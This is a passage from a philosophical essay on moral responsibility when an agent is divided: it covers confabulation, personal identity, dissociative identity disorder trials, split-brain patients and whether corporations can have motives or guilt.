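In a reply published alongside the article, George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, argued that goals must compete for a common currency of reward, since otherwise nothing could settle which of them prevails. In other work he describes a person as something like a population of bargaining interests. A drinker who expects that one drink tonight will lead to others tomorrow has more at stake in refusing it, so his long-term interests can restrain his short-term ones. If Ainslie is right, a person's goals form a system that learns from consequences, including other people's anger. That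 would explain why blaming people can be useful, but it would not show that they deserve it.

Huang and Bargh say that behaviour is selected at the level of goals but expressed and understood at the level of the individual. Their model is compatible with Sripada's view if we distinguish between goals that come from what a person cares about and goals that a situation happens to activate. The participants' liking for the rude man seems to have come from the task they had been given, whereas Ruth's goal came from a lifetime of loving her brother. We should also be cautious about the evidence, because other researchers have failed to reproduce some well-known experiments on unconscious influence, including one of Bargh's on how fast people walk.

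### Doris on explaining ourselves together

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the American philosopher John Doris accepts that people often don't know why they act and that reflection is an unreliable guide. He argues that they are still responsible when their behaviour expresses their values. By values he means strong, lasting desires for things they want for their own sake, which they use to justify their plans. People can be responsible in this way even if their values conflict or they are mistaken about what they value.

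Doris argues that people come to express their values largely by explaining themselves to one another. These explanations are often partly false, but they can still help people live by their values. For example, a man tells his friends that he gave up a well-paid job to see more of his children, when he was also afraid of being sacked. His friends believe him and ask about the children. He would now be embarrassed to spend every weekend at the golf club, so he takes the children swimming. His explanation was inaccurate when he gave it, but it helps him become the father he wants to be.

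This gives confabulation a useful role that most theories of responsibility overlook. It also means that a person's unity lies partly outside her head, in what she and other people expect of her. But shared explanations can hide values as well as express them. The manager's colleagues may agree with her that a covering letter was stiff, and their agreement makes her less likely to discover her reluctance.

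Doris's account also works better for patterns than for single decisions. If Ruth tells her sister that family has to come first, and then protects their brother for years, her explanation may become true. But it was not yet true when she altered the ledger, because she had not put anything first. She was still responsible for altering it, and that is easier to explain by the care that moved her than by the story she told later.

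### Can a set of connected states deserve anything?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's existence over time consists only in a body and a series of connected mental states. He called this view reductionism, because it denies that any further fact, such as a soul, makes someone the same person over time. One might conclude that nobody can deserve punishment for a past crime, since no such fact links the person punished to the person who committed it. Parfit thought this extreme conclusion was defensible, but so was rejecting it.

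Parfit was more willing to say that desert can fade. He suggested that a criminal deserves less punishment if few direct links of memory, intention and character still connect him to himself at the time of the crime. Parfit imagines a man of 90, a worthy winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was 20, and suggests that the man may no longer deserve to be punished.

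The example is persuasive partly because he has become a better man. If a war criminal lost most of his memories in an accident but kept the same hatreds, he would have fewer links to his past, but fewer people would want to let him off. Which links remain seems to matter more than how many. Millgram also questions whether psychological connection is what makes someone the same individual. A butterfly has no psychological connection to the caterpillar it used to be, but it is the same animal, because that change is part of how such animals live. He thinks people can also properly discard most of their goals and memories.

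Buddhist philosophers discussed the problem many centuries earlier. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena says that "chariot" is just a convenient name for parts arranged in a certain way, and that a person's name is too. The king asks how anyone could then be answerable for past deeds. Nagasena describes a thief who claims that the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. The thief is still guilty, because the mangoes he took grew from the ones the owner planted. Similarly, a person's later states come from the earlier ones.

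Causal connection alone isn't enough to pass on guilt, since a father's crimes may also help to cause his son's character. Nagasena could answer that the causal links within one life are of a special kind, but he would then have to explain why that matters for guilt.

The eighth-century monk Shantideva used similar ideas to argue against anger. If someone hits you with a stick, you are angry with the person and not with the stick. But hatred drives the person just as the person drives the stick, so Shantideva says you should hate the hatred instead. Modern interpreters disagree about what this implies for moral responsibility. Charles Goodman thinks Buddhists should reject it altogether. Mark Siderits thinks they can keep it, because it belongs to a useful way of speaking in which there are persons, and not to the ultimate description, in which there are only impersonal events. Siderits's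 answer preserves the practice of blame, but a useful way of speaking may not be enough to justify a punishment as severe as ten years in prison.

### Sebo on agents that last a few seconds

In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo asks how much responsibility would survive if each agent existed for only a few seconds. A person could still live for decades, but as a long series of agents. Each would be directly to blame only for what it did in its own few seconds.

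Sebo argues that surprisingly little would change, because we already hold people responsible in various ways for what others do. A getaway driver is complicit in a murder. Someone who hands a gun to a dangerous man is to blame for a result he could foresee. If twins with the same character both drive home drunk and only one hits a child, the family can criticise the other twin, since he would have done the same. And a president may have to apologise for a war that she always opposed. Sebo thinks that a person's successive selves are related in much the same ways, only more closely. Like presidential administrations, each has little time and has to build on what the others did.

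Sebo applies this to three unfaithful husbands. The first is always half looking for an affair, though he doesn't realise it. Sebo holds that agents can share an intention without being aware of it, so the self that comes home is complicit in the affair, and its ignorance of the plan is no defence. The second man looks for an affair only when he is out with his friends, and afterwards he hides what he did. His usual self is complicit in the lie but not in the affair, although it should have seen the affair coming. The third discovers a side of himself he hadn't suspected on a trip to Las Vegas, then goes home and confesses. His usual self is not complicit in the affair or to blame for failing to foresee it, but it would have been tempted too, and it must make amends. Sebo thinks that this man can fairly say "I was someone else", as long as that isn't all he says.

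The three men seem to deserve different responses, but we could explain the differences without dividing each man into short-lived agents, because the third man planned nothing, foresaw nothing and told the truth. Sebo expects this reply and doubts that it can explain every case without adding many new conditions on responsibility. But in these cases the explanation uses only planning, foresight and honesty, which we already consider when we judge a single agent. Sebo's argument works better as a reply to the worry that nobody could be held accountable if agents were so short-lived. Most demands for apology and repair would still be justified, though on his view nobody would be directly to blame for anything she did a minute ago.

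### Ruth's responsibility

The suggestion that only part of Ruth is responsible fits her case badly. The second husband in Sebo's example has one outlook at the bar and another at home, so we can at least say in which one he wanted the affair. Ruth felt both cares at the same moment and weighed them against each other. It was Ruth, not her love for her brother, who kept the accounts and who could hear a complaint from the neighbours or repay the money. A neighbour who says he blames only the sister in her is best understood as saying what he blames Ruth for.

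The view that Ruth is only partly responsible is more appealing. If another bookkeeper, Dean, hid his own brother's theft and had never cared about the neighbours, they could reasonably be angrier with him than with Ruth. Arpaly and Schroeder can explain this by saying that Ruth's motive conflicts with another deep attitude and is therefore less well integrated. A simpler explanation is that Ruth has more regard for the neighbours than Dean does.

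To separate these explanations, suppose that Ruth had never cared about the neighbours either, and that her love for her brother conflicted with an equally deep concern for her own reputation. She would be just as divided, but the neighbours would have little reason to be less angry with her than with Dean. Her regard for them therefore reduces the blame, rather than the division itself. Even that regard may count partly against her, since she knew better than Dean what a winter without heating would do to them.

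Ruth is therefore fully responsible, meaning that the whole decision is hers to answer for, though she deserves less anger than Dean. Frankfurt would deny this because he requires wholeheartedness. Korsgaard can accept it because Ruth settled the matter from a single point of view, and Sripada can accept it because he thinks it is enough that one of Ruth's cares moved her.

Korsgaard's reason would no longer apply if the loyal sister and the good neighbour had separate memories, made separate plans and could each use Ruth's hands without consulting the other. The neighbours would then have to find out which of the two had altered the ledger, and whether the other could have prevented it.

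## Who is responsible when one body has more than one centre of control?

American courts have faced something like this imagined division of Ruth in trials of people with dissociative identity disorder, who seem to act under the control of different identities at different times. Surgeons produced another kind of division by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy.

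### Dissociative identity disorder

Under the American Psychiatric Association's current criteria, people with dissociative identity disorder have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory too large to be ordinary forgetting. These symptoms must also distress them or make it hard for them to function. Until 1994 the Association called the condition multiple personality disorder. Clinicians call the personality states alters, and they call the one that usually deals with the outside world the host.

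In May 1991 a nurse named Bridget Denny-Shaffer posed as a medical student at a New Mexico hospital and abducted a newborn boy. She drove him to a former boyfriend's house in Texas and told the boyfriend that the child was his. In *United States of America v. Bridget M. Denny-Shaffer*, Circuit Judge Holloway (1993) describes her childhood of beatings and sexual abuse, and an occasion when she talked to one of her own daughters without recognising her and remembered nothing of it the next day. Experts for both sides diagnosed multiple personality disorder and agreed that her host personality, Gidget, had not consciously taken part in the abduction. The government's expert thought that an adolescent alter called Rina and another alter had probably taken the baby together.

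Psychologists disagree about how the disorder begins. On the trauma model, a young child who suffers repeated abuse copes by keeping these experiences apart from the rest of her mind. On the sociocognitive model, which Nicholas Spanos defended in the 1990s, people learn from films, books and therapists to interpret their distress as the work of several selves. Diagnoses rose steeply after *Sybil* (1973), a bestselling account of a woman with 16 personalities, as the sociocognitive model would predict. In support of the trauma model, Constance Dalenberg and colleagues found in a 2012 review that trauma and dissociation were still linked after researchers accounted for people's tendency to fantasise. Some long-standing critics of the trauma model now favour combining the two models.

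Spanos's theory doesn't imply that patients are pretending, since a woman who has learned to experience her anger as someone else's may be unable to stop. Some defendants do pretend, however. Kenneth Bianchi, who took part in a series of murders in Los Angeles in the late 1970s, produced a murderous alter called Steve under apparent hypnosis. The psychiatrist Martin Orne told him that people with the disorder usually have at least three personalities, and Bianchi soon produced another. Dinwiddie, North and Yutzy, who considered the diagnosis largely unvalidated, argued that examiners could not tell the disorder from malingering by its symptoms. They also doubted that there was a proven way to establish that alters are truly unaware of one another.

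### Does memory fail to pass between alters?

Rafaële Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally tested 11 patients in 2012 to see whether one alter could recognise details from another alter's life. Each patient took part as an alter who reported not knowing the details. Words appeared on a screen, and she had to pick out a few she had just memorised and reject the rest. Suppose the other alter's best friend is called Anna. If the name means nothing to the alter doing the test, she should reject it as quickly as any other unfamiliar name. The patients' responses indicated that they recognised the other alter's details, although they reported no memory of them.

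This doesn't show that the patients were lying. The wife in Levy's example chose her anniversary necklace without remembering that it was her anniversary, and an alter's response to a name might similarly depend on information she cannot bring to mind. Recognising a name is also much easier than recalling a whole evening. But the result counts against the idea that alters are separate minds with no access to each other's memories. The researchers recommended changing the diagnostic criteria to describe the amnesia as something patients experience, without implying that information has failed to pass between alters.

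### Are alters separate people?

In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), written with Stephen Behnke, the legal scholar Elyn Saks argued that someone with dissociative identity disorder is not criminally responsible for a crime unless all of her alters acquiesced in it. An alter acquiesced if she took part in the crime, or could have prevented it and didn't. Saks thought this conclusion followed whether alters are separate persons, person-like centres of consciousness, or fragments of one deeply divided person.

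Saks used six conditions from Dennett to argue that alters could be persons. According to these conditions, a person is rational, has states such as beliefs and desires, uses language, is self-conscious, has moral claims on others and has moral duties. Some alters seem to meet all six, and they may also have their own memories and regard one another as different people. If they are persons, imprisoning Denny-Shaffer for what Rina did would also imprison Gidget, who is innocent. Saks appealed to the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail.

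Behnke later joined the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in arguing against her. In *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, they reply that Dennett's conditions distinguish persons from things like plants and animals, but cannot be used to count persons. Mark Twain meets all six conditions and so does Samuel Clemens, but they are the same man. An ordinary man in a particular mood also meets them, and nobody thinks his moods are separate people.

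Under their own test, two alters are parts of one person if they share a whole body and brain and their memories lead back to the same experiences, such as a first day at nursery before the disorder began. Each alter may remember that day now, remember a time when she remembered it, or be linked to it by a longer chain of memories.

Shared memories alone would not be enough to make alters one person. Parfit imagined a surgeon transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body. Both people who woke up would seem to remember his childhood, but they could live in different cities and never meet. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke avoid this problem because alters also share one body and brain.

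Rovane would object that the number of persons depends on whether the alters share projects and try to make their thoughts fit together. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke answer with a man who has extreme manic depression. When he is manic he thinks he is a great artist and sees no point in suicide, and when he is depressed he sees no point in his art. No project carries over between the phases, but he is plainly one man. A defender of separate persons could say that he at least thinks of both phases as his own, whereas Rina doesn't think of herself as Gidget. This difference is real, but it may only show that people with the disorder have a false belief about themselves. Treatment also often aims to integrate the alters, and few people who accept the diagnosis believe that successful treatment might end someone's existence, as it might if the alters were persons.

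### Can one person lack the control she needs?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke accept that showing alters are not persons does not answer Saks's argument about a divided person. If alters are fragments of one person, the alter who acts may lack much of what that person knows and values. Saks compares acting in this condition to sleepwalking and acting on a hypnotist's suggestion.

The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews make a related argument in "Identity, Control and Responsibility" (2002). They agree that there is only one person, but argue that she is often not responsible because dissociation deprives her of the control over herself that responsibility requires. For example, a woman who remembers nearly hitting a cyclist after a party can leave her car at home when she goes to the next one. But if one alter has that memory and another goes to the party, the memory may not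 help her.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think a court should ask whether the person knew what she was doing and could control it at the time, however divided she was. They point out that nobody can now control what they did yesterday, and forgetting it would not excuse them. In their view, Gidget's inability to undo what Rina did is no different.

The comparison with yesterday's thief answers an objection about Gidget, who came back too late to prevent the abduction, but not Kennett and Matthews's objection, which concerns the person at the moment she acted. The thief could have considered everything he cared about before he stole. If dissociation prevented a mother from considering her concern for other parents while she was taking a baby, she had less control than the thief, even if she understood that she was taking one.

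### What the courts decided

| Case | Charge | Decision on appeal | Whose state of mind the court considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Grimsley* (Ohio, 1982) | Drunk driving | Reversed the conviction because the trial court had wrongly refused a jury, but rejected the defences based on the disorder | The alter in control, on whether the driving was voluntary; the host and the alter, on insanity |
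| *State v. Rodrigues* (Hawaii, 1984) | Rape and other sexual offences against girls | Reversed the trial judge's acquittal because a jury should have decided whether he was sane | Each personality, with particular emphasis on the one in control |
| *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (federal, 1993) | Kidnapping | Reversed the conviction because the trial judge had ruled out an insanity defence | The host as well as the alters |

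Robin Grimsley said that a report of a lump in her breast had made her become Jennifer, an impulsive and frightened alter with a drinking problem. She then drove with more than twice the blood alcohol level at which Ohio law presumed a driver to be under the influence. Her lawyers argued that she had not acted voluntarily, since Robin did not know Jennifer was driving and could not control it. In *State v. Grimsley*, Judge Black (1982) replied that there was only one driver, and that it did not matter which state of consciousness she was in as long as she was conscious and acting by her own volition. He added that if Robin's poor memory of the drive excused her, the law would have to excuse every defendant whose memories are blocked.

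Part of the difficulty in the Hawaii Supreme Court's *State v. Rodrigues* (1984) was that the experts disagreed about who had acted. One psychiatrist found a single personality. Four found two and blamed the second. The last, who had treated Rodrigues for about 600 hours, found three and blamed the third, called Lucifer. One of the four had never seen a case of multiple personality before, and made his diagnosis after talking to another of the experts for four hours in the court corridors. Justice Hayashi wrote that each personality "must be examined" under the ordinary test of insanity. He also cited Grimsley's case with approval and refused to divide criminal accountability among the "inhabitants of the mind", though commentators often treat his approach as a separate rule. According to the court's summary, the person is responsible if the personality in control was responsible. Sinnott-Armstrong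 and Behnke observe that the court never explained what should happen if some alters were innocent and others guilty.

In Denny-Shaffer's case, the federal insanity defence required her to prove that a severe mental disease had left her unable to appreciate what she was doing or that it was wrong. The trial judge considered only the alters in control, and neither expert could show that those alters were insane. Holloway thought it unreasonable to ignore evidence that the host had not known about the abduction. The appeal court therefore held that a jury could consider the host's state of mind. It did not declare Denny-Shaffer insane or hold that the host's innocence must always lead to acquittal.

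Judging responsibility only by the host's state of mind would be hard to defend. Denny-Shaffer's expert described the host as the personality that society recognises as the person, but that recognition doesn't give Gidget, the host, the authority to speak for the whole person. Suppose a host plans to steal a baby and leaves a note telling a childlike alter to collect "our baby" from the hospital, which the alter innocently does. A court would acquit if it considered only the alter in control and convict if it considered only the host. Conviction seems the better result here. In the real case, where the host was unaware, it is much less clear that her state of mind should decide the matter.

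Psychiatrists' general statements about liability also leave the question open. Beahrs says that wrongdoers are liable only if they know what they are doing and why, and are able to choose otherwise. If "why" means the motive, this standard would excuse the manager and many people who have no disorder. Courts usually require much less. In Grimsley's case, nobody had to show that Jennifer understood why she drank.

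Later courts have also disagreed about whether juries should hear such evidence. The Washington Court of Appeals (Judge Ellington, 1998) reversed William Greene's conviction because the trial judge had excluded evidence about the disorder. State professionals had treated Greene for it for almost three years before his alleged offences against his therapist. The state's Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in 1999. It accepted that the diagnosis was genuine, but held that experts had no reliable way to connect it with legal insanity. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that excluding the evidence completely had denied Greene a fair chance to defend himself.

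### What could the acting alter reach?

In *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, Murphy and Washington (2022) argue that we can rarely tell from a diagnosis whether someone is responsible, because responsibility depends on how her symptoms affected her in the situation. For dissociation, this suggests asking what the acting alter could not access, and whether it would have given her a reason to stop. Jennifer did not need Robin's memories to know that drunk driving is dangerous. She would have had a better excuse if Robin alone had known that they were taking a medicine that made the effects of alcohol far stronger.

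Values are harder to treat this way. Robin may have cared about sobriety in a way Jennifer didn't. Kennett and Matthews could say the person was cut off from her own restraint, while an attributionist could say the drinking expressed something she cared about as Jennifer. Both may be right. If so, the drinking is attributable to her, but she deserves less resentment for it.

The host may also be responsible for what they do between an alter's appearances. Hindley (1994), in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer and Multiple Personality Disorder*, imagines a gentle host called Abe and an abusive alter called Bob. Abe doesn't know that Bob exists, but he often blacks out and wakes in strange circumstances. If Abe has woken with blood on his shirt three times and told nobody, it is harder to say he had no chance to prevent the next attack. If the blackouts have only left him in an unfamiliar café,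 he has much less reason to expect violence.

An excuse for an act need not excuse what follows it. Murphy and Washington discuss a woman who cannot help saying something cruel because of her anxiety. She isn't to blame for the remark, but she should still apologise once she is calm. Holloway mentions evidence that Gidget may have been present during parts of the later journey with the baby. If she was, and understood that the child was not hers, she could be responsible for keeping him even if she was not responsible for taking him.

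People who treat the disorder, and some who live with it, take a similar view of later obligations. In its 2011 guidelines, the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation advises therapists to hold the whole person responsible for what any alter does, even if she reports amnesia or a lack of control. Some people who describe themselves as plural, not all of whom have a diagnosis, also expect all their alters to help apologise and make amends. They know from experience that alters can sometimes cooperate, which a theory that treats alters as entirely separate minds would overlook. But therapists can hold someone responsible without blaming her, as a way to help her recover, and a rule that makes it easier to live with others does not show that anyone deserves prison.

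### The surgery that separates the hemispheres

Unlike people with dissociative identity disorder, split-brain patients have had the main connection between their brain's hemispheres cut. Surgeons began cutting this band of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, in the 1940s to stop seizures spreading across it in some patients with severe epilepsy. Most patients seemed surprisingly normal afterwards, but from the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found striking effects when they showed pictures to one hemisphere at a time. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes first to her right hemisphere, and vice versa. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech.

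In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a teenage boy, P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to choose related pictures from a row. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, which could be used to clear snow. When Gazzaniga asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that produced his answer had not received information about the snow. Gazzaniga later called the system in the left hemisphere that makes up such explanations the "interpreter".

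P.S. sincerely gave the wrong reason for pointing to the shovel, like the participants in the choice-blindness experiment who explained why they had picked a face they had not chosen. But nobody had switched the shovel, and the sensible reason for pointing to it was still available somewhere in his brain. His right hemisphere also understood more language than most split-brain patients' do. When the researchers asked what job he wanted, he said he would be a draughtsman, but his left hand arranged Scrabble letters to spell "automobile race". So some part of him may have been able to indicate the real reason for the shovel, even though he did not say it.

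### Does consciousness divide?

Sperry thought that the operation left two separate streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They asked two patients to report whether a shape had appeared and where it was. If consciousness had divided, the patients should have been able to report a shape on the left only with the left hand, and a shape on the right only with the right hand or in words. But they could report shapes on either side with either hand or aloud, though they could not tell whether two shapes on opposite sides matched. Pinto and colleagues concluded that each patient was one conscious agent who received visual information in two parts and could not combine them.

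Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and others replied that two streams could produce the same results. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and one hemisphere can pick up cues from slight movements that the other causes. If the patient's eyes shift to the left, for example, his speaking hemisphere can use the movement as a clue to where the shape was. Such cues could convey a shape's location more easily than its details, which would explain why patients failed to compare shapes. Pinto and colleagues doubted that cues could account for such accurate reports. The experiment tested only two patients, so it makes undivided consciousness a serious possibility but does not establish it.

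In 2025 Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues compared six patients who had undergone different versions of the operation. Patients with a complete cut showed the expected signs of disconnection. But one patient still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, and activity in that patient's two hemispheres was coordinated much as it is in people who haven't had the operation. Because such a small connection can be enough to coordinate the hemispheres, researchers need to know exactly which fibres each patient has kept. The finding doesn't show what happens to consciousness when no connection remains.

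### Schechter on two minds in one person

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere supports its own experiences and intentions, and mostly cannot share them directly with the other. Yet neither mind thinks of itself as one of two. When a patient says "I", he means the whole human being, and his right hemisphere also supports thoughts about that human being. Schechter holds that two persons in one body would have to be able to recognise each other as distinct.

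This explains why P.S. took the choice of the shovel to be his own when he saw his hand pointing to it. Roelofs's hyper-married couple also give up thinking of themselves as separate individuals, but they can use each other's evidence, whereas the two minds of a split-brain patient largely cannot. On Schechter's view, a person can therefore have a single identity without having a common point of view for deliberation.

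Alters often do regard one another as distinct. Rina, for example, told the government's expert that another alter had been with her when she took the baby. Schechter's reasoning therefore has the odd implication that Denny-Shaffer, whose brain was never cut, comes closer than P.S. to being two people. But meeting Schechter's requirement may not be enough by itself to make alters two people. Kennett and Matthews have compared alters' belief in their separateness with delusions in other disorders, where nobody thinks that believing in a second person creates one.

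### Who shook the wife?

Gazzaniga described an early split-brain patient who grabbed his wife with his left hand and shook her violently while his right hand tried to stop it. Conflicts like this are rare and tend to occur soon after the operation. If the man has one consciousness, as Pinto and colleagues would suggest, we need to know whether the shaking came from anger he could have restrained or from a failure to coordinate his movements. He might be much like Frankfurt's addict, who sees what he is doing and struggles against it. Or the movement might express no attitude at all, and then he would have as good an excuse as someone with a tic.

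Some philosophers have thought that a split-brain patient is two people. If so, one person attacked the wife while the other tried to protect her, and punishing the attacker would mean punishing her defender. On Schechter's view, there is only one person to hold responsible. But the mind that tried to stop the left hand may have had no part in the decision to attack, so we still need to ask how much blame he deserves. Unlike Ruth, he may never have been able to weigh his reasons for attacking against his reasons for stopping.

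We also don't know how well either hemisphere can make moral judgements alone. Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2010 that six patients with complete or partial cuts judged actions mainly by their results and gave little weight to what the agent believed. One patient heard about a waitress who served sesame seeds to a customer, wrongly believing that they would make the customer ill. The patient judged this permissible, adding that sesame seeds are tiny and don't hurt anybody. The researchers suspected that his speaking hemisphere lacked information from regions on the right that help people think about others' beliefs. Six patients are too few to support a general excuse, especially as such patients usually manage well in everyday life.

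The wife can ask her husband to sleep in another room or to see his surgeon without deciding how many minds he has. He can understand the request and act on it, even if he cannot say why his hand attacked her. If he ignores the danger and the hand attacks her again, she can blame him for that neglect. To resent him for the first attack, she would need evidence that it expressed anger or contempt, and his account, though sincere, may be no better informed than P.S.'s story about the chicken shed.

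## How can an organisation have a motive that none of its members has?

Committees routinely combine their members' views, and sometimes arrive at a view that hardly any member holds. The two hemispheres of a split-brain patient, by contrast, mostly cannot combine their information.

Suppose the three directors of a bus company, Nora, Owen and Priya, must decide whether to close a village route. They agree that it should close only if two conditions are met: the route loses money, and the company ought to put its finances before the needs of the few people who use it. Owen thinks the villagers' needs come first. Priya would put the finances first, but she thinks the accountant has overstated the costs.

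| | Does the route lose money? | Should finances come first? | Should the route close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on closure, the route stays open by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and accept the conclusion that follows, it closes, although only Nora thinks it should. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a version of it in courts with several judges.

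With a third premise, the company can act against the wishes of every director. Suppose the route should close only if closing it would also be compatible with a promise the company made to the council. Owen and Priya think it would be, but Nora doesn't. Each premise now has a majority of two to one, so the company closes the route. Yet each director rejects one premise, and so thinks the route should stay open.

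### Decision or motive?

The majority views in the table are inconsistent, so the company has to overrule a majority on at least one question. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives them equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. A group's attitudes still depend on what its members think, but we can't always discover its view on a question by asking members for theirs.

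In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit describe an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and acts on both. A group can do this if its procedures keep its attitudes reasonably consistent over time. List has since compared such groups with AI systems. List and Pettit consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side, and controls which option it takes. The bus company seems to qualify, since it can read the villagers' letters, discuss them and reopen the route.

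One might object that the real decision belongs to whoever chose the voting procedure. If the chair made the directors vote on each premise because she knew this would close the route, her motive explains the closure. But if the company has always voted this way, there may be no one who chose the procedure.

The vote produces a decision of the company's own, but not yet a motive of its own, because two of the three directors in the table personally want finances to come first. A motive that no member has would be a priority that keeps guiding what the company does even when nobody in it shares that priority. Suppose the founders made it company policy to put finances first, and tied managers' bonuses to cutting losses. All three directors later retire, and their successors privately think that villagers matter more. But the new directors believe their job is to apply the policy, so the company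 keeps closing village routes. The policy now explains why the company closes them and what the closures are meant to achieve.

We could test this by seeing what the company does when the council offers to cover a route's losses. If it keeps the route open, it was probably pursuing money. If it refuses and starts complaining about a shortage of drivers, it may have another motive. The same test applies to what companies claim to value. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company that presents an action as expressing certain values is sincere only if those values guide it. A bus company that says it closed a route to reduce emissions is insincere if emissions did not influence its choice.

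### French's internal decision structures

The American philosopher Peter French gave an early account of how individual acts become a company's act in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart showing who has authority over what, and rules, including its basic policies, for recognising a decision as the corporation's. When people act through this structure and in line with policy, the corporation acts for its own reasons. A director might vote for closure because a taxi firm has bribed him, while the company's reason is still to cut its losses.

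French's account separates the company's reasons from those of the people who vote, but it works best for motives that the company has officially adopted. Suppose the bus company's written policy is to answer every complaint within ten days. Over the years, staff have learned that managers mind late replies to people in the town but not to people in the villages. Nobody decided this, and it contradicts the policy, yet it may be better evidence of how the company regards villagers than anything the board has voted for.

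### Can a company show ill will?

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) allow for such unofficial attitudes. They imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme, that is committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. Its commitments respond to new information, fit together reasonably well and guide what it does, so they work like beliefs, desires and intentions in rational action. Some of these commitments come from a vote, while others develop from small changes in employees' behaviour that colleagues tolerate or reward until they become normal.

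An organisation's commitments can also differ from its members' views because the board sees only some of the options. Directors who care about rivers may approve a polluting project because their subordinates have already discarded the cleaner proposals. According to Björnsson and Hess, a company's actions can express something like good or ill will, depending on its commitments. On this view, villagers could complain of the bus company's disregard for them even if every director wished them well.

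Passengers have practical reasons to care about this. *Corporate Moral Credit* argues that our view of a company's motives affects whether we trust it or feel grateful to it, much as it does with people. It adds that the motives need not be pure, so a company can deserve credit for keeping a route open even if it also expects to gain customers.

But blame seems to require more than a motive. If a fully responsible agent must be able to feel guilt, it is hard to see how a company could be one. LeBar (2019) points out that Björnsson and Hess have to show that the collective itself has the necessary capacities, not just that its members do.

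Björnsson and Hess answer with another story about Acme. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and an initial investigation suggests this is true. The board adopts the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, pays for environmental work and begins an expensive cleanup. Some employees become more careful without consciously deciding to. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was mistaken. Björnsson and Hess call Acme's state a moral equivalent of guilt, because it directs attention to the wrong and leads to repair and reform.

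A sceptic will say that Acme is only protecting its reputation. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company may have a settled commitment to compensate people it has harmed, and may act on it even to its own disadvantage. The commitment might have begun as a way to look good, but so might a person's habit of apologising. We could test whether a real company has such a commitment by looking at what it does when only its own engineers know about a leak.

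Guilt is also painful, and Acme feels no pain. Björnsson and Hess doubt that the painful feeling is necessary for responsibility. They add that a company trying to change its values will clash with its old habits, and that this disruption, which it wants to avoid, can satisfy the demand that wrongdoers suffer. This is the least convincing part of their argument. Reorganising a department may be disruptive and unwelcome, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer to feel what he has done.

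Björnsson and Hess argue only that if companies can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires, they can also have the equivalent of guilt, and they accept that some readers will reject both. On Shoemaker's theory, a company might be answerable for its judgements but not accountable, because accountability requires empathy. Björnsson and Hess could reply that the important part of empathy is noticing other people's interests and responding to them for their own sake, which a company could organise itself to do.

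### Do only the members have motives?

The American business ethicist Manuel Velasquez denied that corporations can have intentions of their own in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983). He argued that someone is morally responsible for an act only if he formed the intention and carried it out with his own body. A corporation has no body, so all its acts are acts of its members, who have their own intentions. David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), also holds that corporations cannot form intentions or choose autonomously. Lampert (2016), in *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations*, blames the mistaken belief that corporations are moral agents for the weakness of campaigns for corporate social responsibility, and would treat corporate social responsibility as a political matter instead.

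These critics can explain every step in the closure of the village route without mentioning a motive of the company. The directors want to do their job properly, the manager wants her bonus, and the driver wants his wages. But the same wishes would have led the same people to open new village routes if the policy had rewarded that. Their motives explain why they carry out the policy, but not why the company's behaviour is directed at saving money rather than serving villagers. To explain that, we have to mention the policy and the bonuses.

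Velasquez could accept this and say that a policy is only a rule people follow, and that its direction comes from the founders, who did have motives. That is often true, but it does not explain practices that developed without anyone intending them, as with the complaints. The more serious doubt is whether a state that merely directs behaviour is enough for moral responsibility. Complicated company procedures will not persuade people who think that only a being with feelings can show contempt.

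Velasquez also worried that blaming corporations lets guilty individuals escape and harms innocent ones. If the bus company is fined, for example, passengers may pay through higher fares. But people can blame the company without excusing its directors. If one person hires another to commit a crime, both can be fully responsible, and Björnsson and Hess say the same of a company and its managers. The new directors know what the policy does to villagers and can change it, so the villagers can blame them for keeping it. The driver has much less power, and it would be unfair to treat him as if he had chosen the policy.

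### What takes the place of introspection?

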